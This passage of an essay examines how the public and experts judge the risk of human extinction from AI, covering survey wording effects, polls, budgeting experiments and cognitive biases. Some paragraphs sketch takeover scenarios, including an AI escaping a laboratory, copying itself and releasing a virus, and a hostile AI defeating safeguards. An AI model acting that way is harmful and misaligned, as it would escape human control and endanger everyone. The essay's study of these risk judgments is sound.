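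The institute then asked people from the same sample the questions in a different way. It showed them the odds of about ten other events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for extinction. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for any cause, which was 750,000 times lower than before, and 1 in 30 million for AI.

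Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thinks many people don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000 because they rarely deal with such small chances. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

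The new survey both changed the format and added examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples may have been anchors, like the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. When the institute later removed the least likely ones, several people gave the lowest number still on the list. As Karger said, they might be very poor at judging small probabilities, or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

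Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The correct answer is about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against a known figure in this way.

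Both of the public's answers are hard to accept. A species with a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out every 78 years would last more than a billion years on average, far longer than mammals have existed. With a 5% chance, it would last about 1,600 years. Humans have survived more than 100 times that long, though for nearly all of that time they had no nuclear weapons or AI.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, reports that people generally see a 5% risk as smaller than a 1 in 20 risk, although the two are equal. Someone who wants to describe a small danger may therefore choose a higher number when answering in percentages. This could explain the direction of the change, but hardly its size.

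Asking when extinction will happen gives yet another impression. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of people gave a time frame of 100 years or less. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who sees a small chance of extinction this century can still expect it to happen much later, or never. But a newspaper could report that the public is worried or calm depending on which result it used.

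### Wording effects among AI researchers

Differences in wording have had much smaller effects in surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the late-2023 survey by AI Impacts, which randomly gave each researcher one of three similar questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general, 5% for the one about advances in the next 100 years, and 10% for the one about people's inability to control advanced AI.

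This is a little like the Linda puzzle. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because loss of control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. But different people answered each question, so no individual researcher was inconsistent. And since people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

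*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The median for a similar question in the 2023 survey was 5%. The surveys reached different researchers at different times, so the questions' wording may explain little of the difference.

All of these questions asked for percentages. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods discusses the worry that researchers who write 5% may mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%. It also reports that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that unusually worried researchers did not inflate the result. But the medians would also match if 5% were the number people write when they mean "unlikely, but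 possible".

When Karger gave the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tested the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are probably harder to sway, because they have more practice with small probabilities or have already thought about the subject. But even a tenfold change in their answers would be about as large as the gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

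The public's 5% is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people and experts agree about the danger. The comparison between people's estimates and the probability they require for top priority is more reliable, because the percentage format may inflate both numbers. Someone who estimates the risk at 5% but requires 30% is saying that extinction isn't likely enough to come first, whatever they mean by the exact numbers. The ranking of the eight issues avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on percentages.

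### Dividing money between several risks

People who do want to prevent extinction still have to decide which dangers to spend money on. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how well they do this. Humanity has to survive every risk, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one:

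(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃) × …

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk without extra spending, v is the amount spent on reducing that risk, and a is how much each unit of money adds to the chance of surviving it.

Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its overall chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% would help more than raising the 40% to 80%, even though adding 40 percentage points sounds much better than adding five. The first change multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while the second only doubles it, to 3.2% (4% × 80%).

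The best plan is to start with the risk that has the lowest ratio of s to a, meaning that survival is unlikely but money helps a lot. Spending on that risk raises its ratio. Once it matches the ratio of the next-lowest risk, the money should go to both.

In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million between three risks. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but they didn't give enough extra to those that humanity was least likely to survive. They also spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness on a scale from 0, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.10, when all three get equal shares. Participants averaged 1.03, while the best plans averaged 0.83.

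A second experiment tested two ways of making the problem easier. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group also saw how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget went to that disaster, which was the information they most needed. Neither change improved people's decisions. The extra information seemed to confuse the second group, since 59% of them failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third of the others.

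Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall chance of disaster, so that they don't have to combine the risks themselves. They haven't tested this, and their participants were members of the public, not officials. In the task, the last million dollars spent on a risk did as much good as the first. In real life, the best projects often get money first and later ones achieve less, so spreading money across several risks can be sensible.

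The multiplication matters much less when each risk is small. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one danger and a 95% chance of surviving another, adding one percentage point to either raises the chance of surviving both by almost the same amount (0.95 or 0.99 points). People who accept the public's 5% or the superforecasters' 1% will therefore rarely go wrong if they compare projects by how many percentage points of risk each one removes.

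For pessimists, it can matter a lot which risk is reduced. Suppose someone gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving AI and a 95% chance of surviving pandemics, or 9.5% overall. Eliminating pandemic risk would raise the overall chance to only 10%, while improving the odds of surviving AI from 10% to 15% would raise it to about 14%.

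## Does the public overlook the danger from advanced AI?

Most adults in the United States say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, which suggests that cognitive biases do not hide the danger from most of the public. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), and only 11% were not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

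Because one poll can mislead, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys that recruited people at random. It leaves out panels that anyone can join, because they can give absurd results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question.

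In all five surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, though the numbers depended on the answers offered. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good and 55% chose harm.

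Pew has asked its question since 2021, and the "more concerned" group grew from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even though AI has improved enormously. People may have reacted to AI's arrival and then stopped paying attention to its progress. But the question only compares concern with excitement, so someone who was already more concerned than excited could have become much more worried without changing their answer.

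Most Americans also want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including more than half of both Democrats and Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

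The 73% figure covers only Americans, though, and they aren't typical of the world. Gallup polled people in 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This doesn't show that people elsewhere are unworried about extinction, because someone can like AI and still fear where it is heading.

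### Why another study found little fear

In March 2026, the headline *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) seemed to contradict all this. The article described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of 402 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Most disagreed with the statements "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

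Guingrich and Graziano's research was recently published, but they had collected the answers in June 2023. The age of the data alone doesn't explain the difference. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

The wording probably matters more. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will kill everyone might well disagree that they worry about AI taking over the world, since they don't expect it to happen and the phrase sounds like a film plot. The same person could easily be "somewhat concerned" that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. "Could" and "potentially" both soften the claim, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction.

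The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters directly whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 27% said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano, June 2023 | Whether they agreed that they worried AI would take over the world | Most disagreed |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
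| Jain, May and June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it is likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Fear of extinction from AI has probably grown, but the polls don't establish by how much. The table's figures rise from 46% to 73% in three years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites a YouGov figure of 37% for March 2025, which would make the recent rise look even steeper. But Quinnipiac used softer wording than YouGov, and YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. YouGov had also just asked respondents in its 2023 poll whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in developing it, which may have made them more worried.

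A poll question about concern also can't show whether people judge the probability correctly. A very concerned person may think extinction is almost certain, or may think that even a 1% chance is intolerable. The polls are evidence against the idea that most Americans have never considered the danger or find it too absurd to worry about, but they don't rule out that people underestimate it.

### Worry and priority

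Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people when they vote or decide what to spend time on. Someone can be very worried about AI when a pollster brings it up and not think about it again for a month.

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to list AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters listed it. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and didn't list AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with about 5% of other voters. These figures are rough because of rounding.

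This is hard to attribute to people underestimating the risk, because these voters had already called extinction likely. It resembles the earlier finding that Americans put the chance of extinction from any cause at about 5% but ranked preventing it sixth out of eight issues.

The words "and don't care" in Jain's title go too far, though. Each voter could name only two issues, so a voter who put AI third would count as not caring. Some may also expect extinction in a few centuries, which gives them little reason to put AI ahead of this year's prices. Other major concerns also competed for those two places. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the November elections. Shepard (2026) lists healthcare costs, the deficit and inflation among the main worries in *Americans See Health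 Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*.

Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. This fits the flood research, in which people bought insurance after a flood and not before. The comparison is less comforting for extinction, since voters can't react afterward and would have to react to a smaller disaster first.

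A poll about AI reminds people of AI before they say whether they are worried. An open-ended question about the country's biggest problem would better test whether the danger is on their minds.

### Would people accept a cost?

Large majorities support safety measures that would slow AI down. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a poll from the same month that also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

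But most of these people wouldn't notice any loss from slower AI, at least at first. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China in AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that the results don't show which goal people would choose if they couldn't have both. A harder test would be to ask how much extra tax people would pay for safer AI, as economists asked about birds and drinking water.

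People have been quicker to act against data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. Gallup found similar opposition in the spring, with 48% of Americans strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion in the 2026 elections.

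AI became an election issue, even though few voters in The Argument's poll had put it among their top two issues a few months earlier. But much of the anger was about electricity bills and jobs. Blocking a data centre may save a household money, so opposition to data centres isn't evidence that people would give anything up to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Immediate harms

Some critics think the debate about extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

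The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In every case, people were much more worried about the present harms. Worry about one danger evidently doesn't have to reduce worry about another.

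The availability heuristic would lead people to worry more about AI's present harms than about human extinction, since they can recall a biased decision or a friend who lost a job but nothing like extinction. We would also expect the same worries from someone with no bias. Some people have already lost jobs to AI, while nobody knows whether it will ever kill everyone. A person can reasonably worry more about a small harm that is happening than about a huge one, if they think the huge one is unlikely enough.

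Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll were also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI, rather than sharing researchers' fear of losing control of it.

### An evening at Harvard

If people resist the idea of extinction because it is unfamiliar, hearing the arguments might change their minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking audience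 questions.

The survey asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The reported rise from 50% to 70% uses the midpoint of each range, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose by only about six percentage points.

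People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| Knowledge before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This could mean that newcomers had been missing good arguments, or that they were easier to persuade because they didn't know the replies. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which would be good only if the answers were right. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were just two people, so that figure means little.

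The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By comparison, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, and 70% of US voters did in a 2023 poll. The audience's initial estimate of the risk was also about ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023, although the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded.

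Fewer than half of the roughly 180 people present completed two surveys that could be matched. Some may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator ran the study. The event shows that an hour of argument can move some interested people a little, but not how it would affect people who think the idea is ridiculous, since few of them would have come.

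### Does inaction need a bias to explain it?

In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Swiss-based researchers Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) gave 13 people a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, showed each of them one of three invented crises, such as a blackout caused by AI, and then interviewed them. Most of them knew about some of the risks but felt they could do nothing about them. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" The researchers had expected to find that people deny the risks.

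Meier and colleagues stress that their study is exploratory. They chose the 13 people for convenience and had no control group. Attitudes to AI became more negative after people read the scenarios, but every scenario described AI going badly wrong, and none was about extinction. Meier and colleagues also call some answers biased without showing that they were mistaken. For example, they treat one person's belief that AI would mainly benefit their own work as optimism bias, although that person may have been right.

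Still, people who don't underestimate the danger may do nothing because they are resigned to it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job, then brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. One truck driver can indeed do almost nothing to control AI. Even people who could do something have little incentive to act alone, because everyone benefits from safer AI whether or not they helped bring it about.

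Distrust is another possible reason. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the parties on it has no reason to vote on it, and may sensibly name healthcare as a top issue instead. The political scientist Matt Levendusky told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

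These explanations lead to different predictions. If voters ignore AI because the parties offer no real choice, they should pay more attention to it once one party takes a clear position that the other opposes. If they ignore it because they feel helpless, they should act where they think they can win. Local campaigns against data centres fit that prediction, though concern about electricity bills explains them just as well. If more urgent needs come first, people with secure jobs and good health insurance should give AI a higher priority than others do. But if people are numb to very large harms, none of these conditions should make much difference, and even secure voters with a clear choice would treat extinction like any other political issue.

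## Could the same biases lead people to overestimate the danger?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and they could be too worried. The biases that might make people underestimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe can also make them overestimate it, and some mostly lead to overestimates.

### Detailed stories

Students thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and experts make the same mistake about world events. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky describes an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran on professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly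 higher probabilities, although its scenario required an invasion as well as a break in relations. The invasion probably made the break easier to believe by providing a reason for it.

Details can also affect what people will pay for insurance. In a 1993 study, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, those asked about the flight home offered $17.19, those asked about both flights offered $13.90, and those asked about the whole trip offered $7.44, although that policy covered the most.

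A story about an AI that escapes from a laboratory, copies itself around the world and releases a virus may therefore become more convincing with each detail, even though each one should make the story less likely. The same goes for reassuring stories. Yudkowsky describes someone who isn't worried about war with microscopic machines because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until a defence exists, and keep doing so indefinitely. That reassurance holds only if every step succeeds.

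The conjunction fallacy has held up fairly well, though results depend on how researchers ask the question. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, tested it in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. Asking how many women fit each description, instead of how probable it was, did not remove the error. A 2021 replication by Feldman's group in Hong Kong also found that asking about numbers of people does not remove it. In the 2001 study, the error did disappear with some wordings once the experimenters took the irrelevant items off the list, but Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about why.

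### Many steps or many ways to fail

People also misjudge combinations of events that have no story attached. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble going back before the next draw. Most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Both times they chose the worse bet, since the half-red bag gave a 50% chance:

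Seven red marbles in a row: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

At least one red marble in seven tries: 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the probability of a single event, such as 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it far enough for the number of events. Someone who makes this mistake will overestimate the danger from AI if a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, and underestimate it if survival requires many things to go right.

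Suppose there are seven safeguards against a hostile AI, and each has a 10% chance of failing independently of the others. If the AI has to get past all seven, the chance of disaster is one in ten million (0.1⁷). If one failure is enough, the chance is 52%. But if an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard can defeat them all, the chance is 10% in both cases.

Much of the debate about AI is over which of these cases is closest to reality. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is like the case where one failure is enough, because any of several causes could bring it about, including some nobody has foreseen. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead divided the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. In a 2021 report he gave each step a probability between 40% and 95%, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The product was about 5%, though he later raised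 his estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an event look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six hurdles and roughly even odds of clearing each. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who clears five hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his odds at the sixth should be better than even. People also tend to avoid giving any step a probability close to 100%, even when that is justified.

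For *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared guaranteeing safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a failure. Another, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, expected people's own AI assistants to block attacks by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. They disagree about whether other defences would contain a single failure.

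Pessimistic conclusions about AI in the podcasts relied on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. If each premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 54% for a pessimistic argument of average length and 56% for an optimistic one. The number of premises is therefore almost no reason to prefer either side.

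### Dread and dislike

Slovic and colleagues found in the 1970s that dread strongly affects how risky people think a technology is. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many at once, and an AI that could kill everyone fits this description about as well as anything could.

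Dread can be reasonable. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths, which are a poor measure of the risk of a rare accident that could kill thousands. But dread can also lead people to choose a greater danger over a smaller one. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in a year.

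People also tend to judge a technology's risks and benefits by how much they like it, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high thought the risks were lower, and people who read that the risks were high thought the benefits were lower. The link between the two judgments was stronger when people had to answer quickly.

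Emir Efendić and colleagues replicated most of this in 2022, with one exception. Reading that a technology had few benefits didn't make people think it was riskier. That makes it less likely that people overestimate the danger of AI just because they find it useless.

The affect heuristic could still make Americans overestimate the danger of AI, because more of them view it negatively than positively. In most of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, the heuristic should make people underestimate the danger. Yudkowsky thinks it once led him to do the same. When he first considered new technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it.

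### Ignoring the odds

A person can also judge a danger's probability correctly and then ignore that probability when deciding how to respond. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and thinks it is most common when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid either a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. The median answers were $1 and $18 to avoid losing $20, and $7 and $10 to avoid a painful electric shock, so the probability made much less difference for the shock.

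The evidence for this effect is mixed. In another experiment in the same paper, participants chose between cash and a kiss from a film star. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated that experiment in 2018 and did not find the original effect.

Someone who pictures everyone dying might be as alarmed by a 0.1% chance of extinction as by a 10% chance. Someone who multiplies the probability by the eight billion people alive would get eight million expected deaths in the first case and 800 million in the second. That person can take both risks seriously but should care much more about the second.

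Most Americans don't seem to neglect probability when they set priorities. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, the median American required a 30% chance of extinction before making its prevention the highest priority. Someone who neglected probability would have required a much lower chance.

### Availability cascades

In 1999 Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how a whole society can come to fear a small danger through what they called an availability cascade. A vivid case gets attention, so people recall it easily and think the danger is common. Some people then take their neighbours' worry as evidence, while others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem heartless. The resulting talk makes the danger even easier to recall. One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. A 1989 television report about the risk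 of cancer in children caused a national panic, which Kuran and Sunstein thought was far out of proportion to the evidence.

Even careful people can start a cascade. Suppose people study a danger separately, each has a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion, and they announce their conclusions one at a time. If the first two say the danger is real, a third who has concluded otherwise should still side with them, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, so a thousand people may end up agreeing because of two people's evidence. If the danger isn't real, the first two have a 16% chance of both being wrong (0.4²).

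The sudden rise in concern about AI between 2022 and 2023 looks a little like a cascade, since open letters and news reports about extinction appeared in 2023. But ChatGPT had just come out, so people also had new evidence about what AI could do. A cascade can also keep people calm. When AI researchers stayed silent for fear of looking weird, their colleagues couldn't tell how many others were worried.

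### Expecting the end of the world

Some people may fear AI partly because they already expect the world to end. For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from five religious groups and one nonreligious group. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

The survey also asked who or what would cause the end, how much control people felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then answered questions about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. AI was included under technological risks, so only about a fifth of participants considered it.

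Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* that people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw global risks as more severe. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent disaster. Those who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) gives martial law and spending a tenth of national income as examples of these measures. It also reports that beliefs about the end explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were.

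These results don't show that apocalyptic beliefs make people overestimate the danger from AI, since nobody compared the participants' answers with the true size of any risk. Someone who says humans will soon end the world has more or less said that some human-made risk is severe, so the two answers partly measure the same opinion. And believing that God will cause the end seems to make people less willing to act.

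### Who becomes an expert on AI risk?

Surveys of specialists can exaggerate a danger even if no specialist is biased. Suppose 100 people study the arguments about AI. Ninety conclude that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and return to other work, while the other ten conclude that it is 30% and become specialists in AI risk. The average estimate among all 100 is 3.9%, but the average in a survey of the specialists would be 30%.

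Self-selection of this kind probably affects some well-known estimates. Many of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetups. The institute later studied people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried participants in that study came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The organisers had wanted worried participants, so it would be wrong to quote that group's estimate of 20% as the view of experts in general.

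Self-selection doesn't explain all the concern among experts. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. AI companies may also attract people who think the danger is small, which would make surveys of their staff too reassuring.

### Do forecasters assume that nobody will react?

People often respond to warnings, and a forecast that ignores this will be too gloomy. Stefan Schubert, who later led the experiments on how people judge extinction, called this mistake "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. For example, many people expected computers to fail when the year 2000 began, but programmers had spent years fixing the problem and little went wrong.

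Experts' estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on the safeguards they assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards against these risks, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Anyone who quotes the no-safeguards result as a forecast is assuming that nobody will react. The survey's definition of catastrophe also included financial losses of more than $100 billion, so the results give little idea of how likely the experts thought extinction was.

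Forecasters can also overestimate how well society will respond to a threat. People often act only after a disaster, as when they buy flood insurance after a flood, and nobody could act after extinction. A good response to AI therefore probably depends on smaller accidents happening first and people treating them as warnings. Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreement about how well society would respond to dangerous AI was one of the main reasons the worried and sceptical groups made different forecasts.

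### When does an explanation count against a belief?

Both sides of the AI debate sometimes use psychology to explain why their opponents are wrong. In *Why They Disagree*, six podcast guests blamed complacency or denial for delays in making AI safe. On the other side, two guests attributed fear of AI to robot fiction or other cultural influences, one attributed it to clever men's anxiety about losing status, and one compared it to a new religion. These explanations made up only about one in twenty arguments about extinction. Most of the rest concerned AI itself and whether people could control it.

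People often compare fears of AI to religious beliefs. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* likens fears of superintelligent AI to the biblical story of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is a final crisis that leads to redemption. But this resemblance doesn't make the danger unreal, since nuclear war also resembles a biblical apocalypse and nuclear weapons exist.

A debunking argument, as philosophers call it, tries to discredit a belief by explaining what caused it. It works best when the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, then hears that an expert is worried about it. If such experts worry about 90% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones, the chance should rise to 25%. But if this expert worries about 90% of both, her opinion is not evidence, and the chance should go back to 10%. It should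 not fall to zero, because an explanation of her worry is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. If she has given an argument, other people can still check it, whatever caused her worry.

A debunking argument also needs evidence that the proposed cause influenced the belief. In the comments on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary, one reader suspected that people who work on AI safety are biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Another noted that the worried group trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did, and asked whether it did so on every subject. Trusting such arguments only about AI would suggest special pleading, while a group that trusted them on every subject might still be wrong, but not because of a bias towards doom.

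Yudkowsky warned that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds if they use that knowledge only to dismiss those who disagree with them. He cited experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and spent more effort criticising the ones they disliked. Those who knew most about politics were the most biased. Taber and Lodge also found that reading both sides made opinions more extreme. That result now looks less secure, because in three large experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, people generally moved towards the evidence they read.

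### Two groups that could not agree

The adversarial collaboration on AI, which ran in April and May 2023, tested whether people who disagreed about the risk would move closer together if they understood each other better. It included 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments.

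Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out an important point, which the worried group had put first in its own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics may therefore have been picturing a catastrophe that happens only if every safeguard fails, while the worried group pictured one that is avoided only if every safeguard holds.

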